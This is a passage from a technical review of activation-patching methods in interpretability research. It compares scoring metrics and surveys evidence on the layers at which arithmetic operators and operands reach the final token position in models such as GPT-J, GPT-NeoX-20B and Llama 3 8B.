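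There may also be a gap between the two curves. Suppose patches at the sign stop working at layer 12 and patches at "=" start working only at layer 16. Between those points, later layers must get the operator from somewhere else. The obvious candidate is the second number, which sits between the sign and "=". For a patch there, the answer to look for is 18, not 12. The operator might instead be spread over several positions, so replacing just one of them isn't enough.

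If the curves overlap at half height, the model may be copying the operator gradually over several layers. The same overlap can appear if the change is abrupt for each pair of prompts but occurs at different layers for different pairs, so that only the average looks gradual.

### Choosing a score

Log-probability is one of several scores a layer curve can show, all computed from the logits. If a patch raises the logit $z_t$ of an answer $t$ by a small amount and leaves the other logits alone, $\log p(t)$ rises by $1 - p(t)$ times that amount, and $p(t)$ by $p(t)(1 - p(t))$ times that amount. Log-probability is therefore sensitive to the logit while an answer is unlikely, but saturates, or hardly changes, once the answer is nearly certain. Probability changes most in the middle of its range and hardly at all near 0 or 1. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability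 by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, give an example of saturation from work on prompts that forbid Llama 2 to say the correct answer. Going from 99% to 99.9999% takes an increase of 9.22 in the answer's logit, but the log-probability rises by only 0.01 nats. On a layer curve, this change would be invisible. They use the log-odds instead:

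$$\log \frac{p(t)}{1 - p(t)} = z_t - \log \sum_{v \neq t} e^{z_v}$$

The sum on the right leaves out $t$, so raising $z_t$ by $c$ raises the log-odds by exactly $c$, wherever the answer started.

Saturation hides real changes, but log-probability can also show a rise that has nothing to do with the operator. Suppose that a patch raises 12 from −5.0 to −3.0. Its probability has gone from 0.7% to 5%, a sevenfold increase, and a plot of this curve alone would suggest that some of "times" has arrived. But suppose also that 10 has risen from −5.5 to −3.5. That is the same 2.0 nats, and 12 leads 10 by 0.5 both before and after:

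$$-5.0 - (-5.5) = 0.5 \qquad\qquad -3.0 - (-3.5) = 0.5$$

The patch has only flattened the distribution, which can happen without any change in the logits of 12 and 10. If the patch lowers only the logit of 8, by about 3.1 from its value at layer 4, the probability of 8 falls from 90% to 30%. Since probabilities must sum to 1, every other token, including "banana", gains 2.0 nats of log-probability. Using log-odds doesn't avoid the problem, because 12's log-odds also rise by about 2.0.

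The logit difference between two answers avoids the problem if the two are well chosen. The sum over the vocabulary that turns logits into probabilities is the same for both, so it cancels:

$$\log p(a) - \log p(b) = z_a - z_b$$

A table of log-probabilities is therefore enough to calculate every logit difference. The difference between 12 and 10 stays at 0.5, which correctly shows that nothing specific to multiplication happened. The difference between 12 and 8 rises from −4.9 to −1.8 only because the patch lowered the model's confidence in 8, but the rise looks like strong progress towards the hybrid answer. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this false positive. They still trust the logit difference most when metrics give conflicting results, partly because each layer adds to the residual stream and so contributes roughly additively to the logits. They recommend calculating several metrics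 anyway, since this takes little compute compared with running the model, and looking at the individual answers behind any difference.

With four candidate answers, plotting the difference between only two can also mislead. In the invented table, 12 leads 8 by 2.2 at layer 15 and by 2.0 at layer 24. A plot of this difference alone would suggest that the operator appears and persists, and would not show that 21 has overtaken 12. It is safer to compare 12 with each of the other three candidates, and to add the curve of an unrelated number, such as 17, to detect flattening.

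Logit differences vary in size from one pair of prompts to another, so researchers often rescale them. Let $\Delta$ be the logit difference between the donor's answer and the recipient's, here 21 and 8. The normalised recovery is

$$\rho = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{recipient}}}{\Delta_{\text{donor}} - \Delta_{\text{recipient}}}$$

where the last two values come from ordinary runs on the two prompts. A recovery of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it moved the output all the way to the donor's. Negative values and values above 1 are possible. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), this rescaled logit difference is now standard in patching work.

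For operators, it answers a slightly different question from the one we want to ask. Suppose that $\Delta$ is −7 in the recipient's ordinary run and +7 in the donor's. At layer 15, $\Delta$ is −3.0 − (−2.5) = −0.5, so the recovery is 6.5/14, or 0.46. This reads as "about halfway to the donor's answer", when in fact the model answers 12 with a probability of 74%. Applied to the whole table, the metrics give:

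| Metric | Layer 4 | Layer 15 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log-probability of 12 | −5.0 | −0.3 | −4.0 |
| probability of 12 | 0.007 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| log-odds of 12 | −5.0 | 1.1 | −4.0 |
| logit difference, 12 minus 8 | −4.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| normalised recovery, 21 against 8 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| is 12 the top answer? | no | yes | no |

One can replace 21 with 12 in the formula, but then neither ordinary run produces the answer of interest. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how models pick the largest of several numbers, has the same problem. The answer it tracks is not correct for the donor prompt either, so the donor's logit difference can be negative. The study uses the denominator only as a common scale, and a recovery of 1 has no special meaning. For the sums, an ordinary run on "6 × 2 =" would provide a proper endpoint.

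Recovery also becomes unstable when its denominator, the reference movement, is small. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) had this problem with one of its scores. Suppose the patch moves the logit difference by 5 in one pair of prompts, where the reference movement is 10, and by 0.3 in another, where it is 0.1. The recoveries are 0.5 and 3.0, with a mean of 1.75, so the second pair dominates the mean even though the patch barely moved its logit difference. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) instead divides the average movement by the average reference movement, which here gives 5.3/10.1, or 0.52. The authorship study switched to a ranking score for its main results, which only measures whether the patched model still ranks the right candidate first.

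The last row of the table leads to the exact-answer rate, which is the share of pairs in which the target is the model's top answer:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\arg\max_v z_v^{(i)} = t_i\right]$$

Papers also call the exact-answer measure interchange intervention accuracy, and Yan calls it strict transfer. It is easy to understand, and a flattened distribution doesn't inflate it, but it registers only changes in the top answer. A patch that raises the log-probability of 12 from −5.0 to −0.9 scores zero if 8 is still at −0.7. So a sharp step in an exact-answer curve, such as Yan's jump from 0% to 100% between layers 16 and 17, doesn't prove that the underlying scores changed all at once.

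It helps to report rates for several answers together. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) patched one attention route in three small transformers. On average, 25% of the outputs still matched the recipient's answer and 68% matched the donor's. The remaining 7% matched neither, which a single rate would not have shown.

All these formulas assume an answer of one token. For longer answers, *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens, each given the correct ones before it:

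$$\log p(a \mid x) = \sum_{i} \log p(a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* includes the token that ends the answer when scoring it. Without that token, the score for "12" would also count every output that begins "120". The number-comparison study scores only the first digit in its exact-answer rate. The study notes that this counts some mixed answers as successes, where patching produced the right first digit but the wrong remaining digits.

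### How much the choice of metric can change

In their guide, Heimersheim and Nanda patched GPT-2 medium on a prompt about the city of the Eiffel Tower and plotted the same runs using several metrics. The rank of "Paris" jumps at around layer 15. Its probability jumps at around layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly, and the log-probability is nearly flat after that. Depending on which curve they saw, a reader could place the important layer at 15 or at 17, or see no special layer.

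In 2023, when papers had not yet settled on a metric, Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice affected the evidence for the best-known claim of the time, that GPT-2 recalls facts at the last token of the subject. They patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, the largest version, in windows of five layers at every position, and added up the effects over the layers. The last subject token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle subject tokens when measured in probability, but only 1.22 times when measured in logit difference. When they used noise instead of a second prompt, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the metric determined which tokens had the larger effect.

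They also found that probability can miss components that lower the correct answer's score. One attention head in GPT-2 small does this to the correct name in a task about who received an object. In the runs they patched into, that name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no component could lower it by more than 0.03. The head's effect of −0.022 did not stand out from the rest, and only the logit difference and one other metric detected it. The hybrid answer has the same problem before the operator arrives. Its probability is then 0.7% and can barely fall, so a probability curve can't show a layer that lowers its score.

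Zhang and Nanda recommended the logit difference, and most later work has followed them. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also reports probability for tasks with more than one correct answer, such as naming any year later than a given one. For these tasks, the probabilities of all the correct answers can be added up.

### How firmly does a curve fix a layer?

Published curves are nearly always averages over many pairs of prompts, and an average can have a shape that no single pair has. Suppose that the log-probability of "12" jumps from −5.0 to −0.1 at layer 12 in half the pairs, and at layer 18 in the other half. From layer 12 to layer 17, the average is −2.55, which corresponds to a probability of 8%, although half the pairs are at 0.7% and the other half are at 90%. The average curve suggests a slow build-up in two stages, even though each pair makes a single abrupt jump.

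The curves in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* could be of either kind. Across 160 pairs of prompts, each with one short-term and one long-term prompt, recovery at the last position climbs from below 10% to about 80% between layers 20 and 27 of a 36-layer model, a pattern the paper calls a staircase. Patching in the two directions gives nearly the same curve, but one direction starts to rise a layer or two earlier and reaches higher thresholds later. The layer where the effect begins therefore depends on the threshold, even for curves measured this well. The plots include 95% confidence intervals. A narrow interval means the average is estimated precisely, but individual pairs may still differ widely.

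The remedy is to look at each pair separately. *Negative Before Positive* (2026), which studies how models process positive and negative sentiment, records the layer with the largest effect for every prompt and uses the distribution of these layers as its main evidence. For the sums, the natural choice is to record the first layer at which 12 overtakes 8. In the example above, these layers would form two groups, at layers 12 and 18.

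In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied how much effects vary between inputs. They patched individual connections between components of GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of a connection's effect was about half the mean. When they estimated the effects from gradients, a fast approximation that many researchers use, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

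For exact patches, averaging over many pairs makes this variation less of a concern. If the effects in a set of independent pairs have a standard deviation of half their mean, the average over 100 pairs has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{100}$, or 5% of the mean. A larger problem arose when Méloux and colleagues used the approximate scores to select a circuit, the set of connections that matter for a task. They drew 100 new datasets at random from the original one, with repeats allowed (bootstrapping), and selected a circuit from each. On average, two such circuits shared only 56% of the connections that appeared in at least one of them.

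A layer curve involves exact patches and far fewer candidates, so it should be more stable. But picking the peak layer is still a selection, and if layers 14, 15 and 16 have similar scores, swapping a few pairs can change which one scores highest. A researcher can test this as Méloux and colleagues recommend, by resampling the pairs, recomputing the curve each time, and reporting the range of layers that score highest.

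It also helps to choose the layers on different data from those used for the final result, because the highest of 32 noisy scores is likely to be too high. *DiploMat* (2026), which tests whether models copy handwritten sums faithfully, picked one of five bands of layers using material from a separate set of writers before running the test items.

The same study computed its intervals by resampling whole writers, because items in the same handwriting are not independent. This can make an interval much wider. One of its logit-lens measures, a share of 0.44 with 20 writers, had an interval from 0.25 to 0.63.

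In operator experiments, the template is the fixed wording into which the numbers go. A thousand sums of the form "6 + 2 =" test many numbers but only one wording. If a researcher tests ten wordings with 100 sums each, the confidence interval should come from resampling both the wordings and the sums. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) averages over 500 combinations of templates and prompts and over both patching directions. This is broader coverage than most, but a single average doesn't show whether the results are similar across templates.

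The layers that pass a patching test may change when the prompt is reworded. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) patched Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, on questions about what a policy requires or permits. With a direct wording, patches at the last position passed the study's test at layers 7 and 8. When the two answer options were swapped, those layers still passed, and so did layer 10. When the prompt addressed the model as an analyst, no layer passed. The main plot uses only six pairs of prompts for each type of question, so chance may have affected the results. Rewording had much less effect on the circuits of Méloux and colleagues, where the average overlap after paraphrasing was 80%, higher than after resampling the data.

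## At which layers do arithmetic operators appear?

The studies below suggest that operator information reaches the last position by about the middle layer, and perhaps a few layers before the numbers do. The evidence that it arrives by the middle layer is fairly good, but the evidence that it arrives before the numbers is much weaker. Some of the studies change the operator and keep the numbers, and others do the reverse. None changes both, as the running example does with "7 × 3 =" as the donor and "6 + 2 =" as the recipient. Such a pair would answer the question directly, because 12 can only come from the donor's operator and the recipient's numbers.

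### "Sum" against "product" in GPT-J

The oldest of these experiments are in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023). They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. The questions followed six templates, from "How much is 11 plus 7?" to "11 + 7 =", with a version of each for plus, minus, times and divided by. Stolfo and colleagues copied the output of one attention layer or one MLP at a time, at one position, from one prompt to another, without replacing the rest of the residual stream. In their main experiment, the two prompts had the same operation and different numbers. In a further experiment, they kept the numbers and changed the operation, for example from "What is the sum of 11 and 7?" to "What is the product of 11 and 7?".

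To score a patch, they used a measure called the indirect effect. If $r$ is the donor's answer, $r'$ the recipient's answer, $P$ the probability in the recipient's ordinary run and $P^*$ the probability after the patch, then

$$\text{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r) - P(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r') - P^*(r')}{P^*(r')}\right] = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r')}{P^*(r')}\right] - 1$$

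In its second form, the measure averages two ratios and subtracts 1. The ratios are how many times likelier the donor's answer became and how many times less likely the recipient's answer became. Say the recipient asks for the product (77) and the donor for the sum (18), and the model starts with probabilities of 0.80 for 77 and 0.001 for 18. A patch that raises 18 to 0.01 and lowers 77 to 0.79 scores about 4.5, although the model still answers 77. A patch that cuts 77 to 0.20 and spreads the difference proportionally over all other tokens makes each of them, including 18, four times as likely. It scores 3 although it transfers no information about addition.

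Stolfo and colleagues checked their results on two-number questions with log-probabilities instead, adding the rise for $r$ to the fall for $r'$. This sum equals the change in the logit difference between the two answers. Using this score gave the same places in the network, so a few extreme ratios didn't produce the pattern. Flattening could still have produced it, because flattening raises this score as well.

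When the prompts differed in their numbers, the effects were large in the first MLP at the number tokens, the attention outputs at the last position in layers 11 to 18, and the MLPs at the last position around layer 20. When the prompts differed in their operator, the effects were high in early MLPs at the operator tokens, then in last-position attention in the early-to-middle layers, then in last-position MLPs in the middle and late layers. The paper describes these last-position sites as the same ones found for the numbers, but doesn't list the operator's layers separately.

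We learn little from the effect at the operator tokens, since changing what the first MLP does at "sum" is close to changing the word. The two sites at the last position are more interesting, but the effect there is harder to interpret because each question followed two solved examples of the same operation. If the operator-swap prompts also used this format, a donor about sums began with two worked sums, and a recipient about products began with two worked products. Information about the operation could then have reached the last position from the examples as well as from the question.

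### Did the late MLPs carry the operator or the answer?

Changing "sum" to "product" also changes the answer from 18 to 77, so this design has the shared-operand problem described earlier. Stolfo and colleagues addressed a version of this problem for numbers rather than operators, by pairing questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, which both equal 32. Swapping a component's output between these questions should still disturb the model if the component carries information about the numbers, but should do very little if it carries the answer.

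In this test $r$ and $r'$ are the same, and the indirect effect simplifies. Writing $x$ for the ratio $P^*(r)/P(r)$,

$$\text{IE} = \frac{(x-1)^2}{2x}$$

This score is zero if the patch leaves the probability of 32 unchanged, and positive if the patch raises or lowers it. Halving the probability, for instance, gives 0.25. Early MLPs at the number tokens should still score high, because a patch that replaces only the 25 with 14 pushes the model towards 14 + 7 = 21.

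To compare the two settings, the study calculated what share of the MLP effect came from last-position MLPs in the second half of the network. It summed $\log(\text{IE} + 1)$ over these MLPs and divided by the sum over all MLPs at all positions. In GPT-J, the share was 40.2% when the answers differed and 4.4% when they were the same. It also fell from 43.2% to 5.8% in Pythia 2.8B and from 36.1% to 7.5% in the first LLaMA 7B. The attention layers, however, kept nearly the same profile, with a peak at layer 13 in both settings.

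This is good evidence that the late MLPs write the answer and that attention brings in the numbers. It doesn't show what happened in the operator swap, where the late MLPs had a share of 31.4%. Both prompts in every fixed-result pair had the same operator, so the test couldn't show whether a component carries "plus" or "times".

Repeating the test with different operators and the same two numbers wouldn't work either, because the answers would rarely match. The equation $a + b = ab$ rearranges to $(a-1)(b-1) = 1$, so the only positive whole numbers whose sum equals their product are 2 and 2. Addition and subtraction give the same answer only when the second number is 0, and multiplication and division only when the second number is 1 or the first is 0. A usable test would have to change the numbers along with the operator, as in 8 + 4 and 6 × 2, which both equal 12.

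Most of the 31.4% probably reflects the answer, because the same MLPs lost nearly all their influence once the answer stopped changing. The attention outputs are more likely to carry operator information. They carried inputs to the calculation in the number experiments and may well do so here too, but that is an inference from those experiments.

The patching results across MLP layers also depend on how the input is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda patched the MLPs at the last token position in GPT-J on addition, subtraction and multiplication questions. For addition and subtraction, corrupting the input with noise gave different results from using a second prompt.

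Replacing the operator with a word that isn't one avoids having a second answer, but it makes the results harder to interpret. *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) compared sentences like "42 plus 34 is equal to" with "42 nothing 34 is equal to" in Llama 2 7B. The correct answer suffered most when the replaced components were attention heads, mainly in layers 12 to 17 of 32, or MLPs after layer 17. The head with the most striking effect, in layer 12, attends mostly to the numbers, even though they were identical in both prompts. Without an operator, the model apparently stops retrieving the numbers in the usual way. An attention output can therefore change with the operator even if it carries only information about the numbers.

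### Layer 14 or layer 37?

More recently, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, used both patching and the logit lens on GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model with 44 layers. The patching result for the operator and what the logit lens shows are more than twenty layers apart. They used prompts such as "Please calculate 78 + 62 =", and the model gets 79% of their larger additions and 95% of their larger subtractions right. They took the attention output at the last position from a prompt that differed only in the sign, "Please calculate 78 − 62 =", and patched it into the addition prompt, one layer at a time. At layer 14, this lowered the probability of the correct sum by more than 30%. From this and their patches of the numbers, they conclude that attention in layers 12 to 19 brings the input to the last position.

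They then applied the logit lens twice per layer, once after attention added its output and once after the MLP did, and looked for tokens that reached a high probability in more than 80% of the queries. For larger additions, "+" did so at layer 37 in 97.6% of queries, with a mean probability of 0.99. For smaller additions, where the numbers and the result were at most 99, it appeared at layer 36. In subtractions, "-" appeared at layer 30. Each sign appeared only after the attention step and was gone after the same layer's MLP.

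The lens probably does not show when GPT-NeoX receives the operator. If it did, the model would do nearly all of its work before it had the information about whether to add or subtract, and several of the study's results are evidence against that.

- In the smaller additions, the lens ranks the correct answer highest from around layers 32 to 34, which is before "+" appears at layer 36. The model can't have been waiting for the sign.
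- The lens also misses numbers that the model must be using. Each of the two numbers becomes the top token at some layer in only 45% to 49% of the larger additions, and in 64% of cases one of them appears and the other doesn't. The model still gets most of these sums right. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that one number must be present in some more implicit form.
- Other tokens pass the same test without being in the prompt at all. At layer 39, "using" appears with a mean probability of 0.99 in 97.8% of the larger subtractions, and "answ" appears near the end for both operations.

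A sign that appears in the lens at layer 37 is therefore weak evidence of where the operator arrives. It may be a late copy with some other purpose, such as a possible continuation of the text. Patching the attention output at layer 37 from a subtraction into an addition could test this. If the answer stays at 140, it didn't depend on that copy. The study reports patching effects for the early and middle layers, and it leaves open whether later MLPs use the numbers and signs that the lens reveals.

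The logit lens shows information late in other models too, even the answer itself. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, trained probes on the last position of Llama 3 8B Instruct, the chat version of the model discussed below. The probes' accuracy at reading the sum rose sharply around layer 16 and was near 100% from layer 19. With the logit lens, the correct sum first became the top token between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30. A similar delay could explain a good part of the gap between layers 14 and 37 in GPT-NeoX, though there is no particular reason to expect an operator ever to become readable as an output token.

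The patching result at layer 14 is also ambiguous. Each earlier layer could have added information about the preceding sign to the vector at "62". Attention could therefore be carrying something like "62, to be added" or "62, to be subtracted" to "=", rather than a separate operator. It could also be carrying the same numbers in different proportions, as the "nothing" experiment suggests.

A fall in the probability of the correct answer is weaker evidence that a layer carries the operator than a rise in the probability of the donor's answer. Suppose 140 normally has a probability of 0.75 and the patch lowers it to 0.45. If most of the lost probability goes to 16, which is 78 − 62, the patched attention output contains something that makes the model subtract. If it goes to 139, 141 and 130, the patch has only damaged the addition. Baeumel and colleagues plot the two answers separately, but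 their discussion quantifies only the fall, and they describe the patch as "removing" the operator information. Patching one layer may not be enough to make the model subtract, because if layers 12 to 19 all contribute, the other seven still carry the original operator. Patching all eight together and reporting the probabilities of 140 and 16 side by side would be a much better test.

### The timetable in Llama 3 8B

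We know more precisely when the numbers reach the last position in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of additions that share one number, such as "123 + 562 =" and "123 + 456 =", and swapped the output of one module at a time at the last position. When the second number differed, swapping the attention output at layer 15 sharply raised the probability of the donor's answer. When the first number differed, layer 16 had this effect. The same two layers stood out for subtraction. Because the donor's answer became more likely, attention supplied a number the model could calculate with and did not just disturb the run.

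When Yan patches the whole residual stream, the corresponding boundary is between layers 16 and 17, where transfer jumps from 0% to 100%. The attention ablation shows the same boundary. Switching off attention from layer 18 upward barely reduces accuracy, but switching it off in layer 17 as well reduces accuracy to about zero. So the attention step in layer 17 is indispensable, and everything after it works on what the last position already has.

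These layer numbers are consistent after adjusting for how each paper counts layers. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) numbers the layers of the same model from 0 and finds that the last position needs to read from other positions only in layers 15 and 16. These are layers 16 and 17 in Yan's numbering, which runs from 1 to 32. If *Modular Arithmetic* also counts from 0, as seems likely, the second number arrives in Yan's layer 16 and the first in layer 17. The attention patterns in *All for One* suggest the same order.

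This also suggests that patching at layer 16 transfers half of the donor's problem, despite the 0% score. If the donor adds 300 and 145 and the recipient adds 212 and 431, the donor's vector after layer 16 should contain 145 but not yet 300. Layer 17 would then fetch 212 from the recipient, and the model would answer 357. Yan's measure would record this as a failure because it counts only the donor's sum, 445, as a success.

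All of Yan's prompts are additions, so neither experiment says when "plus" arrives. They do limit where one could see an operator on its own. For the running example, and assuming that multiplication follows the same timetable, a patch at the last position should give these answers (in Yan's numbering):

| Layer of the patch | If "times" has already arrived | If it has not |
|---|---|---|
| up to 15 | 12 (6 × 2) | 8 (6 + 2) |
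| 16 | 18 (6 × 3) | 9 (6 + 3) |
| 17 and above | 21 (7 × 3) | does not apply |

The hybrid answer 12 can therefore appear only up to layer 15, and only if the operator reaches the last position before either number does. An operator that arrives with the second number at layer 16 would never produce 12, so a researcher who tracked only that answer would wrongly conclude that the model holds no operator at the last position. The two answers for layer 16 are easy to tell apart, so that layer alone would be informative. The table ignores the possibility that layers after the patch read the recipient's plus sign again and undo the patch.

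The last cell is empty because of the results in *All for One*, which tests how much of a model's computation can be removed. In the first 15 layers, Mamidanna and colleagues keep information about the numbers from passing between positions by replacing each position's vector with its average over many prompts that have the same token there and the same operator, but random numbers elsewhere. In the next two layers, the last position can attend to the others. After that, it can attend only to itself and the marker that begins every prompt. The reduced model still solves 98.7% of the subtractions that the full model gets right, 88.7% of the divisions, 85.4% of the additions and 71.0% of the multiplications.

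No information can reach the last position after those two layers, so the information that specifies subtraction must be there by then. The firmest result available on operators in Llama 3 8B is therefore that they arrive no later than Yan's layer 17. This result is strongest for subtraction and weaker for multiplication, where more than a quarter of the correct answers are lost.

### Does the operator arrive before the numbers?

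*All for One* does not establish the earliest layer at which the operator appears. Its averages are taken over prompts with the same operator, so the averaged vector at the last position can already contain "minus" before the two reading layers begin. The averaged vector at the second number, right after the sign, can also contain it, and the operator might move from there to the last position along with the number. Averaging over prompts with mixed operators would help separate these possibilities. If subtraction then failed, the model must have relied on information about the operator that had spread beyond the sign during the first 15 layers.

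A few hints suggest that the operator reaches the last position early. The attention heads that matter most in the two reading layers attend mainly to the numbers or to the marker that begins the prompt, and the paper identifies none that attends mainly to the sign. This would make sense if the last position already held the operator, but it would make equal sense if the heads picked up the operator from the second number's position.

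A test by Mamidanna and colleagues gives a more puzzling hint. They blocked the last position from reading the others in one layer at a time and left the rest of the model intact. As expected, blocking layer 15 badly hurt performance on every task, and blocking layer 16 did so on all but two. Blocking layer 13 (layer 14 in Yan's numbering) also hurt performance, but mainly on problems of the form A − B + C and A − B − C. Yet the stripped model, in which the last position doesn't read the others at layer 13, still solves A − B − C almost perfectly. Mamidanna and colleagues don't explain this discrepancy.

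One possible explanation is that layer 13 brings the minus sign, or something derived from it, to the last position. Blocking that layer would then remove the information in the full model. The information would survive in the stripped model because the average comes from prompts that all contain the same signs. If so, the operator arrives two layers before the first of the numbers, and a patch at Yan's layers 14 and 15 should give a hybrid answer. Nobody seems to have tried this short experiment.

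*Modular Arithmetic* adds suggestive evidence from OLMo 2 7B, which also has 32 layers. In that model, the first number starts to reach the last position at layer 17 in additions and at layer 19 in subtractions. For attention to treat the first number differently in the two tasks, something involved in that step must already depend on the operator by layer 17. However, these layer numbers come from the shape of plotted curves, and the paper doesn't test whether the two-layer gap is reliable.

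The same paper also compares addition and subtraction in Llama 3 8B by finding the MLP neurons that best distinguish digit calculations, such as 7 + 1 in the units place, for each operation. Only 9% to 20% of the top 100 neurons for each digit are shared by both operations. The paper places these digit calculations in layers starting at 15 or 16, as soon as the numbers arrive. This suggests that the operator shapes the calculation almost from the start, but the paper ranked the neurons by how well they separate the problems, not by their effect on the output.

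### How far the models agree

The table puts the results side by side. All of them concern the last position.

| Study | Model and number of layers | What differs between the prompts | Where the effect appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues | GPT-J, 28 | operator | attention in early-to-middle layers, then MLPs in middle and late layers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, 32 | operator word or "nothing" | attention mainly in layers 12–17, then MLPs |
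| Baeumel and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-NeoX-20B, 44 | operator | attention at layer 14 |
| Baeumel and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3 8B, 32 | one number | attention at layers 15 and 16 |
| Yan | Llama 3 8B, 32 | both numbers | whole vector, from layer 17 |

In every study, attention brings in material first and MLPs produce the answer afterwards. The absolute layers are hard to compare, since layer 14 is a third of the way up GPT-NeoX, while layers 16 and 17 are halfway up Llama 3. These figures are not evidence that the operator arrives earlier than the numbers, because they come from different models. Within GPT-NeoX, the GPT-NeoX study places operators and numbers in the same range, layers 12 to 19.

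Models also differ in how abruptly the transfer happens. In GPT-J, Mamidanna and colleagues needed about eight layers of reading, from layer 9 to layer 16, and still kept only 65% of the correct additions. This range largely overlaps with attention layers 11 to 18, which stood out in the 2023 patches, and it makes a window of layers with only the operator less likely in GPT-J than in Llama 3. In Gemma 2 9B, which writes numbers one digit at a time, *Modular Arithmetic* finds that the numbers arrive only at layer 28 of 42.

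The form of the question also matters. With only the two reading layers of *All for One*, the stripped model keeps all its correct answers for "The sum of 5 and 3 is". It keeps 0.5% of them for a story in which John has some cookies, Jane has some more, and the model must say how many they have together, and 0.1% for a short Python program that adds two variables. The program contains an explicit plus sign, so the difficulty may lie in finding the numbers. In the story, no single word has to be the operator, so the layers that hold for "+" and "sum" may not apply.

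Much less is known about the operator at its own position. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) examined it in LLaMA 3.2-3B, on expressions with three numbers. The vectors at the operator signs clustered by the sign's place in the expression and by its precedence (whether its operation must be done before the other one). A probe could read precedence from them perfectly. Swapping some of the dimensions of these vectors changed the model's top answer in several examples, which shows that the model can use this information, but not how often it does.

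Research on newer models has not yet shown at which layers the operator appears. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) patches Gemma 4 12B, a 48-layer Google model, on additions and subtractions presented both as text and as images. The donor and recipient prompts have different results, and a patch succeeds if the model outputs the donor's result. This can show whether a result has the same form after an addition as after a subtraction. Finding the operator would require a donor with a different operation, and the patched model would have to apply that operation to the recipient's numbers.

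## Can an instruction be moved without the material it acts on?

For questions about a text, researchers have run the experiment that is still missing for arithmetic. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, changed both the question and the text between donor and recipient, then patched the whole residual-stream vector at the last position. They call the operator the request, $R$, and the operand the context, $C$, so $R(C)$ is the correct answer to a request about a context. (In this section, $R$ no longer stands for the recipient.)

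Suppose the donor tells a story about Christopher in Valencia and asks for the city, while the recipient tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character. The four possible answers are:

| Answer | Request and context | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | $R_2(C_2)$ | the patch moved nothing that matters |
| Paris | $R_1(C_2)$ | the patch moved the request but not the story |
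| Valencia | $R_1(C_1)$ | the patch moved both, or the finished answer |
| Christopher | $R_2(C_1)$ | the patch moved the story but not the request |

Variengien and Winsor tracked the first three. They call it request-patching when the model confidently gives the hybrid answer, here "Paris".

### Prompts that can be recombined

This design needs prompts whose parts fit together. Variengien and Winsor built a collection called ORION, with 15 tasks in six domains: question answering, translation, factual recall, variable binding, pattern completion and programming. Each prompt comes with a description of its context as a small table (Valencia is the city, Christopher the main character, veterinarian his job) and of its request as a query on that table. Their code automatically checks three rules:

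- Any request in a task must make sense for any context in that task. Every story therefore needs a city, a main character and a job.
- Different requests about the same context must have different answers, each a single token.
- Only one row of the table may match the request, so that the answer is unambiguous.

The second rule ensures that "Paris" and "Bob" differ, since both come from the recipient's story. Two stories can still have the same city, so the hybrid answer could occasionally match the donor's.

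In nearly all the tasks, the answer is already in the prompt and the model has to find it. The translation task, for instance, gives an English article about several experts and a French version that stops just before a name. In the programming task, the prompt ends partway through a call to a function that needs a circle, and the model must supply the variable that holds one. Success with these operators is only indirect evidence about arithmetic, because they select an item, whereas "times" requires the model to compute something new.

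### The request arrives first

The main example is Pythia-2.8B, a 32-layer model, answering questions about stories. In a simpler version of the task, the prompt ends with "The main character is named", which repeats the request right before the answer. The main example removes this cue by ending every prompt with the same words, "The answer is" and an opening quotation mark.

Variengien and Winsor averaged over 100 random pairs of prompts. They divided each probability by the average probability that the model gives correct answers without a patch, so 100% means "as confident as usual". Before layer 13, patching leaves the recipient's answer at 100%. Between layers 14 and 15, accuracy on the hybrid answer jumps from chance to the model's normal level. After layer 27, the donor's own answer is above 80%. (The paper's formal definitions of the first and last boundaries swap the donor's and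 the recipient's answers, but its description of the curve is clear.)

The request thus arrives about a dozen layers before the donor's answer takes over. In Llama 3 8B, by contrast, the numbers in a sum arrive within two layers of each other, and the answer is settled right after. Variengien and Winsor suspect that Pythia computes the request over several layers at the question's tokens, and that attention then copies the result to the last position around layer 15.

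Random pairing makes the probability scores look slightly better than they are. With three possible questions, about a third of the pairs should ask the same one, and the hybrid answer is then the recipient's own. The accuracy score corrects for this by counting the success rate of a randomly chosen request as zero, but the probability score has no such correction. If the patch does no harm in the same-question pairs, an overall score of 70% requires an average of only 55% in the others.

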